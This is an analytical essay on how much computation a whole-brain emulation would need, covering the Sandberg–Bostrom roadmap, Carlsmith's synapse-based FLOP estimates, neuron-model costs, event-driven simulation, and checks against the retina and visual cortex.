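Sandberg and Bostrom list several assumptions besides scale separation. Computability means that an ordinary computer could calculate the brain's activity, or at least all the activity that affects behavior. Component tractability means that scientists can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately. Simulation tractability means that the simulation could run on a computer that people could build. Brain-centeredness means that a model needs to include only the brain and some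 of the body. They also assume that understanding the parts and their interactions is enough, without a theory of the whole.

Three of these assumptions have to hold at the same level of detail, so evidence that each is true somewhere on the list is not enough. If scale separation holds only at single molecules, the components are tractable because molecular mechanics is well understood, but no practical computer could perform the required 10^43 FLOP/s. If it holds at brain regions, almost any computer could run the model, but nobody could yet say what each region computes.

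The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop and founded Carboncopies, went through the list with his interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser. He accepted computability, comparing it to digital audio, which captures what listeners care about without copying a sound with infinite precision. He gave scale separation a "yes-ish". He found it odd to list brain-centeredness, because he saw emulating only the brain as a choice of scope that has little bearing on whether emulation is possible.

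### The workshop poll

Sandberg and Bostrom asked the workshop participants which level an emulation would need, and the consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of level 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics. The consensus range alone spans a factor of a million in computation, from 10^19 FLOP/s (with the arithmetic corrected) to 10^25 FLOP/s.

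Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, but probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that contributes to the brain's computation, a distinction missing from the consensus. The contributions he had in mind were ion channels, which shape how a neuron responds; second messengers, molecules that relay signals inside a cell and can change that response for longer than a spike lasts; the adaptation of proteins with use; and the partly random release of transmitter at synapses. Other participants thought capturing even what is specific to an individual brain would require at least level 5.

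His list is better evidence that these processes matter than that a model has to represent them directly. Chance release is the clearest example, because a level 4 program can draw a random number each time a spike arrives and make the synapse fail at the right rate without representing any molecules. The roadmap similarly suggests that a model may need only the statistics of the clusters of molecules that keep synapses reliable. Second messengers are harder to simplify this way because their effect depends on the cell's previous activity, and a simple rule might not reproduce that in unfamiliar conditions.

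The poll was informal and small. The roadmap thanks thirteen participants, including an economist and several philosophers, but doesn't say how many answered. Carlsmith adds that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended. People who think the brain's important details go down to individual proteins have less reason to attend a workshop on emulating it, so the poll may well lean toward coarse levels. It records what some well-informed enthusiasts believed in 2007. I would not read much more into it than that, but forecasters have since used it as data.

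### From a poll to a probability

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the consensus into a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg drew the required level from a distribution centered on detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level. He looked up the computing cost in the roadmap's tables, then drew a budget between a million and a billion dollars, a future path for computer prices, and dates for the necessary scanning and neuroscience. An emulation arrives when the last ingredient does:

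$$T = \max(T_{hardware},\ T_{scanning},\ T_{neuroscience})$$

Half of the runs that succeeded did so before 2064. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56 percent of the successful runs. In 20 percent of all runs, computers never became good enough. When Sandberg used a different historical record of computer prices, that share rose to 51 percent.

The distribution is narrower than the range of opinions it is based on. If its center is exactly level 5, about two-thirds of the draws fall between levels 4 and 6, and fewer than one in a hundred fall above level 7.5. Yet two of the workshop's dozen or so participants thought that the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9, and the model is meant to estimate when the first emulation will arrive. A wider distribution would have produced more late arrivals and more failures.

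The paper also has a problem with units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he describes as roughly the proteome level. But 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 instructions per second, while the roadmap's figure for the proteome is 10^26 FLOP/s. He warned readers to be very skeptical of the predictions, since the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model is useful because readers can change a guess and see how the predicted date changes.

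### Koene's objection

Koene made a more basic complaint, telling Muehlhauser that the people involved largely agreed that the 2008 document wasn't really a roadmap, because it had no concrete plan for getting to an emulation. It focused on scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which is working out what an unknown system does from its inputs and outputs.

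To identify a system, researchers draw a box around some part of the brain and decide which signals going in and out are important. They record those signals and look for a function that turns one into the other. Koene's example was Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, which used Volterra expansions. In its simplest form, with one input x and one output y, such an expansion is

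$$y(t) = k_0 + \sum_{a} k_1(a)\,x(t-a) + \sum_{a,b} k_2(a,b)\,x(t-a)\,x(t-b) + \dots$$

The first sum adds the effect of each past spike, and the second corrects for pairs of spikes that together do more or less than they would separately. Researchers fit the k values to recordings. The formula has no terms for ion channels or proteins, but the fitted values include their effects.

If this works, the computation needed to model a box depends on how complicated the fitted function is, rather than on the biology inside the box. But the functions can become complicated quickly. With 100 past time steps, a single input has 100 values of k_1 and 5,050 distinct values of k_2, and a large neuron has tens of thousands of inputs. The fit may also fail for input patterns that weren't in the recordings, or after the tissue has learned something.

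Sandberg and Bostrom were aware of the problem. They called estimating a model's parameters from images the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan, and they made deducing function from scans one of their milestones. They noted, for example, that some synapses lack the receptors they need to respond normally but look the same as working ones in electron microscope images. Koene's objection still holds, though, because they had no method for solving the problem.

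Koene's hunch was that an emulation would mix levels, with most of the data coming from one level and closer study in some places or at some times. Such a mixture requires little computation only if the detailed part is very small or not too detailed. Using the corrected figures, running one percent of the brain at level 5 and the rest at level 4 would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, twice as much as level 4 alone. Running one percent at level 6 would take 10^23 FLOP/s, nearly all of it for that one percent.

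### The minimum in 2025

The 2025 report doesn't pick a level. Zanichelli and colleagues instead rate models on seven separate scales, which lets them describe a model with an excellent wiring diagram and crude neurons. They then define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have to count as an emulation at all. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report's website, list its five required properties:

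- It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate map of the synapses constrains its connections.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons.
- It operates on the timescale of spikes.

A good level 4 model could meet all five. The list omits two scales, plasticity and neuromodulation, so a model whose synapses never change could qualify. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such a model would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories. It would fail their criterion 4, which requires a full capacity to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues state that meeting the minimum does not show that a model is accurate. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* notes that no official list of required components exists, and proposes a stricter list that includes some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems.

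The report defines "approximately all" of the neurons in a whole brain as at least 90 percent. Because most neurons are outside the cerebral cortex, a model could omit half the cortex and still meet that threshold. The website's definition is better because it requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume.

According to the website, a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. The FLOP/s figure matches the corrected one for level 4, but that is weak evidence that either is right. For a mouse, the website gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, while the report gives about 10^14. Multiplying the report's FLOP/s per mouse neuron by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, well below the website's figure for a human.

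Zanichelli and colleagues say that it is unresolved how much detail a faithful emulation needs, and that only experiments combined with modeling can settle the question. They leave open whether a model must include individual molecules and their shapes. People who preserve brains in the hope of later revival face the same uncertainty. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports that most favor keeping as much of the molecular structure as possible, in case it matters. Modelers can't take the same precaution as easily, because including everything that might matter could increase the computation needed to run the model by many orders of magnitude.

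## Counting operations from synapses and spikes

The commonest way to estimate how much computation a human brain needs is to count synaptic events. Multiply the number of synapses by the average number of spikes that reach each one per second, and by the operations it takes to handle a spike. Then add the cost of updating the neurons:

$$\text{FLOP/s} = N_{syn} \times r \times c_{syn} + N_{neu} \times c_{neu}$$

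N_syn is the number of synapses, r is the number of spikes arriving at an average synapse each second, and c_syn is the FLOP per synaptic event. N_neu is the number of neurons, and c_neu is the FLOP/s needed to update one neuron's state.

Carlsmith used this method to get his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gives only a low and a high value for most of the synapse factors, so the middle column below uses rough midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

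| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| All synapses, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| All 10^11 neurons, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

Adding the two parts would double each total, but Carlsmith rounds to powers of ten because he thinks the inputs are too rough for anything finer. The synapse and neuron totals match closely, but they don't confirm each other because he did not analyze the parts independently. He started from one FLOP per synaptic event and noticed how much an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover.

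### What one synaptic event costs

The low figure of one FLOP covers the single addition that a point neuron needs for each spike. Artificial neural networks also multiply, because their units pass along numbers that resemble firing rates. But a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so one multiplication and one addition per rate may average less than two operations per spike. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. Most of the estimates he found put synaptic strength at about 5 bits or fewer.

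The high figure of 100 allows for the rise and fall of a synapse's effect. In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this, because the current through the receiving membrane changes over about 20 milliseconds. He added one operation for the weight and at least 10 for learning. With 240 trillion synapses receiving 5 spikes a second, the synapses alone would need about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure what exactly Sarpeshkar had in mind, and two of the experts he consulted thought modelers could easily summarize these currents or leave them out. Carlsmith still rounded up to 100, to leave room for things he might have missed. He allowed up to 100 FLOP per event for learning separately, which didn't change his range after rounding.

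Some of that margin allows for synapses that randomly fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected drawing a random number for each spike to take little computation. The computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it was an open question whether the brain manipulates the odds of release in a more complicated way, in which case a single random draw would not be enough.

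### How often neurons fire

The firing rate matters as much as the number of synapses, and it's harder to measure. Some human neurons have fired more than 300 times a second in brain slices, but recordings from living animals usually give averages between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second.

Energy use provides a second line of evidence. Each spike lets charged atoms flow through the cell's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. Researchers can therefore estimate how many spikes the brain can sustain from the energy available and the energy each spike uses. Peter Lennie did this for the cortex in 2003 and got an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he set every uncertain value to make the estimated energy per spike as low as possible, he still got only 0.94. He estimated that at 1.8 spikes per second the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does,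 and at 13 it would use more than the whole body.

Recordings may also overstate the average firing rate, because electrodes detect neurons by their spikes and can easily miss neurons that hardly ever fire. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent" in this sense.

The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use higher firing rates than Lennie's. Anthony Zador used 1 spike a second and Konrad Kording about 10. Carlsmith gave the most weight to the energy evidence and settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, close to the 0.1 to 2 that AI Impacts had proposed. An average of 10 would raise his upper figure for synapses to 10^18 FLOP/s, but it would also mean that Lennie's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100.

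Lennie's average is over neurons, but the formula needs an average over synapses. The two differ if busy neurons make more synapses than quiet ones. Suppose 90 percent of neurons fire 0.05 times a second and the rest fire 5 times a second. The average neuron then fires about 0.55 times a second. If each busy neuron makes twice as many synapses as a quiet one, the average synapse receives about 0.95 spikes a second, roughly 1.7 times the average for neurons.

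The number of synapses and the firing rate may not be independent either. A spike that drives 10,000 synapses uses more energy than one that drives 1,000, so a brain with more synapses can probably sustain fewer spikes. The right-hand column of the table combines the highest synapse count with the highest rate, so it may describe a brain that needs more energy than the body can supply.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a run with 86 billion neurons firing 7 times a second on average, far more often than Lennie's figures allow. The model had only 47.8 trillion synapses, about half of Carlsmith's low count. Its synapses handled about 3.3 × 10^14 events per second, which is well inside his range because the low synapse count roughly offsets the high firing rate.

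### Why the older estimates agree

Something similar happened with the older estimates. Carlsmith collected about a dozen of this kind, including ones by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the chip designer Carver Mead (1990), Bostrom (1998) and Kurzweil (1999). Here is how those four got their totals, and what they would have got if they had assumed one spike per second.

| | Synapses | Rate per second | Units per event | Total as printed | Total at one spike per second |
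|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Mead | 10^16 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |

The printed totals are all within a factor of ten of each other, but the answer is less settled than this suggests, because the synapse counts differ by a factor of a hundred. Kurzweil combined few synapses with a very high rate, while Merkle used ten times as many synapses and a twentieth of the rate. Mead's factors multiply to 10^17 rather than to his printed total, as Carlsmith's notes suggest, so his agreement with Merkle depends partly on an arithmetic error.

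Kurzweil's calculation assumes that every neuron always fires at its maximum rate, rather than at an average rate. In a 2005 version, he derived this maximum from the five milliseconds a neuron takes to reset, which limits how fast it can fire.

These estimates would be weak evidence even with better numbers, because they all assume, without testing it, that handling a synaptic event takes roughly one simple operation. Carlsmith points out that if this assumption is wrong, none of them is a good guide. They also count in bits, "calculations" or floating-point operations, which aren't interchangeable. In 1996, Robert Freitas multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes a second to get 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by the 64 bits in a supercomputer's word to get about 10^12 operations per second, the lowest figure in the group.

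### The cost of the neuron itself

Updating the neurons can add substantially to the total computation, even though there are at least a thousand times as many synapses. The formula counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once every few seconds, while a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more. This difference in frequency roughly cancels the difference in number, so the choice of neuron model matters. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought, however, that the computation for neurons would be "in the noise".

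Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes only one line of arithmetic per time step. The program records a spike whenever the voltage crosses the threshold, without modeling how the neuron produces it.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model produces the spike from the behavior of ion channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived it from experiments on the giant axon of the squid:

$$C \frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}\,m^3 h\,(V - E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(V - E_K) - g_L\,(V - E_L)$$

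$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x(V)\,(1 - x) - \beta_x(V)\,x, \qquad x = m,\ h,\ n$$

V is the membrane voltage, I is the incoming current, and C is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to hold charge. The three subtracted terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is the largest conductance its channels can have, and each E is the voltage at which its current is zero. m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe the channels' gates, so m³h is the fraction of sodium channels that are open. During a spike, m rises first. Then h falls as the sodium channels shut and n rises as the potassium channels open, which brings the voltage back down.

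Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for Hodgkin-Huxley comes from his 2004 comparison of neuron models. He counted 120 FLOP for each 0.1-millisecond step, assuming that an exponential takes ten operations. The six exponentials in the α and β functions therefore account for half the total. He also promoted his own model, which has two equations and a single squared term, and said it could reproduce the same firing patterns with 13 FLOP per millisecond.

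The physicists Skocik and Long repeated the comparison in 2014 and disagreed in part. Zanichelli and colleagues draw on both papers for their ranges.

| Model | FLOP per ms, Izhikevich | FLOP per ms, 2025 report | 10^11 neurons at Izhikevich's figure, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 4 to 40 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 10 to 40 when run coarsely, hundreds or thousands for accuracy | 1.3 × 10^15 |
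| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | A few hundred to well over a thousand | 1.2 × 10^17 |

The disagreement is mostly about accuracy. The Hodgkin-Huxley model appears to need about ninety times as many operations as Izhikevich's, but Izhikevich ran his own model with time steps ten times as long. His model's behavior can change with the step size, and using steps small enough to prevent this may remove most of its advantage. A modeler who needs accurate spike times therefore can't assume that the simpler equations will take less computation.

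Carlsmith relied on Izhikevich's figures without checking them. His middle setting, 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, is roughly what the Izhikevich model requires. He considered that model a decent default because it reproduces more kinds of firing than integrate-and-fire with about the same amount of computation. His high setting is based on the Hodgkin-Huxley model. His low setting assumes that each neuron needs only one operation every 10 milliseconds, of the kind artificial neural networks use, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

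### Updating at every step or at every spike

The formula at the start of this section counts no operations for a synapse between spikes, but many real simulations perform operations then too. A time-driven program updates every element at each small time step, while an event-driven program updates an element only when a spike reaches it.

This example uses one neuron with 5,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second. The program divides each simulated second into 10,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Updating a synapse takes one FLOP. In both columns below, the neuron itself updates at every step.

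| FLOP/s for one neuron | Synapses update at every step | Synapses update at every spike |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synapses | 50,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Integrate-and-fire update, 5 FLOP per step | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Total with integrate-and-fire | 50,050,000 | 55,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley update, 120 FLOP per step | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Total with Hodgkin-Huxley | 51,200,000 | 1,205,000 |

Event-driven updating reduces the computation for synapses by a factor of 10,000, the number of time steps per spike. At 0.1 spikes a second, the factor would be 100,000. Total computation falls by less, about 900-fold with integrate-and-fire neurons and 42-fold with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, because the computation for the neuron itself stays the same. For 10^11 such neurons, the time-driven total is about 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s with either neuron model. Event-driven synapses reduce this to 5.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with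 integrate-and-fire neurons and 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

So the answer to "which part costs more?" depends on the method of counting. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) gives a formula for the network size at which the neurons and the event-driven synapses cost the same. For a single neuron it amounts to a number of synapses, K:

$$K = \frac{c_{step}}{c_{syn}\; r\; \Delta t}$$

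Here c_step is the FLOP for one update of the neuron and Δt is the length of the step in seconds. With one-millisecond steps, an integrate-and-fire neuron must have 5,000 synapses for them to take as much computation as its own updates. With 0.1-millisecond steps it must have 50,000, more than nearly any neuron has, and a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron must have 1.2 million. Shorter steps increase the computation for neurons but not for synapses, because the number of spikes doesn't change.

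Some programs make the neurons event-driven as well. *Event-driven simulations of a plastic, spiking neural network* (2011) describes this method for integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage between events follows a known formula. The program calculates when each neuron would next fire if nothing else happened, and jumps to the earliest of those times. It resets that neuron, updates the ones it affects, and repeats. To time spikes a thousand times more precisely, a time-driven program needs a thousand times as many steps, while an event-driven one only has to calculate each firing time to a few more digits.

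This helps most when events are rare. A granule cell in the cerebellum with four inputs, each active once a second, receives a spike every 250 milliseconds on average. Suppose its voltage is 10 millivolts above rest, the leak's time constant τ is 20 milliseconds, and the next spike comes after 30. The voltage has by then decayed to

$$10 \times e^{-30/20} \approx 2.2\ \text{millivolts}$$

above rest, and one calculation has replaced 300 steps. But the neuron with 5,000 synapses receives a spike every 0.2 milliseconds, so computing an exponential each time would cost about as much as updating it at every 0.1-millisecond step. This is a good reason to mix the methods. A large cortical simulation published by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues in 2009 updated neurons at every step and synapses at every spike.

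Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to treat this way because their equations have no such formula. Event-driven programs also have to track which event comes next, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that in large, busy networks this tracking can take as much computation as the method saves.

A time-driven estimate also depends on how short the steps need to be. The theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps, and his simulated networks can recognize digits and continue sequences of them. But some integrate-and-fire networks synchronize incorrectly unless a standard program takes steps of about a thousandth of a millisecond. Owls can detect differences of less than ten microseconds between a sound's arrival at each ear, and neurons in their auditory system respond to those differences. If the whole brain needed ten-microsecond steps, the estimate would be a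 hundred times higher than with one-millisecond steps. Carlsmith thought such cases might be rare enough not to matter.

His range depends heavily on the event-driven assumption. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per synapse per step, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, so the lowest estimate equals his highest. He regards the extra work of updating synapses that receive no spike as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's tasks require. This seems right for simple synapses, which add zero when no spike arrives. A synapse whose current fades gradually does change between spikes, but the program can often avoid updating each one separately. If all of a neuron's synaptic currents fade at the same rate, their sum does too, so the program can update only the sum.

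### The two scenarios in the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the cost of two kinds of model by both methods, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. Their "simplified lower-bound" model uses integrate-and-fire neurons. Each spike produces a current that rises and falls along a fixed curve called an alpha function.

The "illustrative moderately complex" model divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels, which is probably enough to capture some of what dendrites do. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each synapse has a limited pool of resources. Each spike uses up part of the pool, which then refills over time, so a spike that soon follows another has a weaker effect. For example, if each spike uses half of what is left, a second spike that arrives before any of the pool has recovered has half the effect of the first.

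Both models leave out neuromodulation, glia and all long-term changes to synapses, so neither could form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues say that neither is an upper bound and that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

The time-driven estimates assume an update to every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. At one FLOP per update, the 10^14 to 10^15 synapses of a human brain would take 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, and a realistic synapse needs more than one FLOP per update. The figure of about 10^19 FLOP/s on the report's website makes sense as a time-driven count. An event-driven count at one FLOP per spike would reach it only if each of 10^15 synapses received 10,000 spikes a second.

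The event-driven estimates treat synapses this way in both scenarios, but keep the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons time-driven. This puts a floor under the more complex model. At Izhikevich's price, the neurons alone need

$$8.6 \times 10^{10}\ \text{neurons} \times 5\ \text{compartments} \times 120\ \text{FLOP} \times 10^{4}\ \text{steps per second} \approx 5 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The same number of integrate-and-fire neurons would need about 4 × 10^15. This hundredfold difference barely changes the total in a time-driven program, because the synapses need far more operations than the neurons. In an event-driven program, the choice of neuron model determines most of the total, so it matters much more whether the simpler neuron is good enough.

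### An error in the roadmap's appendix

Sandberg and Bostrom list published estimates of the brain's computing needs in an appendix to their roadmap. One entry describes 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 compartments modeled with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and gives incorrect totals of about 10^18 FLOP/s and 10^28 bits of memory.

The entry uses Izhikevich's 1,200 operations, which are for one millisecond. The passage of his paper that Carlsmith quotes leaves no doubt about this, since it derives "1200 operations/1 ms" from 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond. The correct calculation is

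$$10^{11} \times 10^{4} \times 1{,}200\ \text{FLOP per ms} \times 1{,}000\ \text{ms per second} = 1.2 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Without the factor of 1,000, the result is 1.2 × 10^18, the number of operations needed to simulate a single millisecond. The roadmap's main table lists 10^22 FLOP/s for the same kind of model at level 5, which is about ten times too high. The two figures in the document are therefore about 10,000 times apart, and the correct one, 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, lies between them.

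For memory, the entry allows 14 bytes, or 112 bits, per compartment:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{4} \times 112\ \text{bits} = 1.12 \times 10^{17}\ \text{bits}$$

That is 14,000 terabytes, close to the 10,000 in the main table. The printed figure is 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which is the result you get if you multiply by the number of neurons twice. It should have looked odd, because it is more than four times the memory listed in the main table for tracking every molecule in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless repeat it as the top of the roadmap's range for storage.

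At the corrected figure of 10^21 FLOP/s, simulating a brain with 10,000 compartments per neuron takes several hundred times as much computation as simulating a time-driven network of point neurons. At the uncorrected 10^18 FLOP/s, it would appear to need less computation than the point-neuron network.

### How much is probably enough

Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10 percent. These estimates allow a probability of up to nearly one half that the requirement lies between the two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. Quoting 10^15 as though he were confident of it would therefore be a mistake.

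He based this on several methods, but gave the synapse count the most weight. He thought the brain's tasks probably don't require a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, partly because simpler models had predicted fairly well when neurons fire. He found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

Some of the experts agreed with him. Zador thought that integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. Others were doubtful. Stephen Larson, who worked on the OpenWorm project's simulation of a nematode, thought very simple neuron models were unlikely to be adequate, and preferred to plan for the most demanding estimates while the question was open. De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, and that many of the field's usual simplifications have no solid scientific basis. Eric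 Jonas said that active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as a neuron that just adds up its inputs. Kording suggested that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has far more channels than synapses.

Researchers disagreed mostly about where to start. Those who start with a simple model that works in a few places want evidence that it fails elsewhere, while those who start with the cell's full machinery want evidence that any of it can safely be left out. Both kinds of evidence are hard to get, because researchers don't know what most circuits in the brain are for and can't record all of a neuron's inputs at once. Carlsmith is mostly in the first camp, and argues that being unable to rule out a high requirement is no reason to make it one's best guess. That is reasonable for a forecaster who has to give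 a number, but less reassuring for someone about to build the machine, who could end up with a computer a thousand times too slow.

The experts he interviewed were not a random sample, and he thinks the way he found them probably favored people sympathetic to low estimates. Several of them said that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, depend a good deal on gut feeling and on the tradition a scientist trained in.

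## Checking the count against the retina, the energy budget and communication limits

Carlsmith tested the counting method on NVIDIA's V100 chip, whose speed is known. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second, so allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting the transistors without knowing what they do therefore overestimates the chip's speed 200,000-fold. A count of synapses could be too high for the same reason, or too low if neurons do more than the count assumes. Other estimates start from the work a piece of the brain does, the power the brain uses, or the messages it sends.

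### Moravec's retina

Researchers know roughly what the retina computes. This thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye passes signals from light-sensitive cells through layers of other neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports on one small patch of the image, mostly on differences in brightness from place to place or from moment to moment. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared this with robot vision, where a program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina seemed to process about ten images a second:

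$$10^{6}\ \text{patches} \times 100\ \text{instructions} \times 10\ \text{per second} = 10^{9}\ \text{instructions per second}$$

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. That is only 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he acknowledged was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons without modeling the neurons themselves. His estimate is therefore for a machine that performs the brain's tasks, and emulating the brain would take more computation.

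Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate, but the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash doesn't appear, and adjusts to enormous changes in brightness. Ten images a second may also be too few, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second.

Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds uncertainty. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls scaling by the number of neurons and getting 10^13. He later preferred to scale by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built too differently to compare by volume, and preferred to scale by the number of neurons.

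Even the retina's size is uncertain. Moravec's ratio implies a volume of about 0.015 cubic centimeters, while Sarpeshkar's measurements give 0.4. With the larger retina, the brain is only about 4,000 times as big and would need 4 × 10^12 instructions per second. Carlsmith collected factors for scaling from the retina to the whole brain, based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and they ranged from 1,000 to a million. Moravec's method therefore gives a range of 10^12 to 10^15 instructions per second.

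### Neural networks that predict retinal cells

Newer models of the retina give much higher figures. To build them, researchers show natural scenes to a retina, record the spikes of its ganglion cells, and train an artificial neural network to predict those spikes from the images. Carlsmith used two such networks. One, from Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), predicts the responses of salamander cells almost as well as the consistency of those responses allows. The other, from Batty and colleagues (2017), captures about 80 percent of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells.

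The salamander network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of activity. Most of this goes to the first layer, which processes the image, so predicting more cells adds little computation. If 2,500 cells share the network, each one takes about 10^7 FLOP/s, and a million ganglion cells take 10^13 FLOP/s. If only ten cells share it, as in a typical experiment, a million cells take 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith used the lower figure but had no clear way to choose the number of cells. The primate network takes about 10^5 FLOP per 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. He assumed one network per cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

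Scaling the two networks up to the whole brain gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his synapse-based range of 10^13 to 10^17 is too low. Nobody had shown that a smaller network would predict the cells' responses less accurately, so the figures may reflect the designers' choices more than the retina's complexity. Carlsmith also found it surprising that the functions Moravec left out could take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as the ones Moravec included.

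Part of the gap arises because Moravec asked how much computation it takes to find edges and movement, while the networks have to predict when particular cells will spike. A forecaster can reasonably prefer Moravec's question, but an emulation needs internal activity that resembles the original's, and for that purpose the networks are better evidence. Their figures might be too low, because the researchers tested the networks on a narrow set of small black-and-white images, and the retina has fewer feedback connections than the cortex and probably changes less with experience.

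### The visual cortex

Carlsmith made a similar estimate from image classifiers. Networks trained to classify images develop units that respond to lines, curves and colors, as cells in the visual cortex do. These networks were also among the best predictors of how those cells respond to images. People can recognize about ten images a second. The classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, so it needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate.

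To get from there to a whole brain, he also had to estimate the share of the visual cortex's capacity used for this kind of task and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to match people fully, since classifiers of the time did much worse on photographs unlike the ones they had trained on. He called the numbers "very made-up".

| | Share of capacity used for the task | Increase in the classifier's FLOP/s | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
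|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1, the first visual area | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, for example, the improved classifier needs 10^12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so 1 percent of the visual cortex is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

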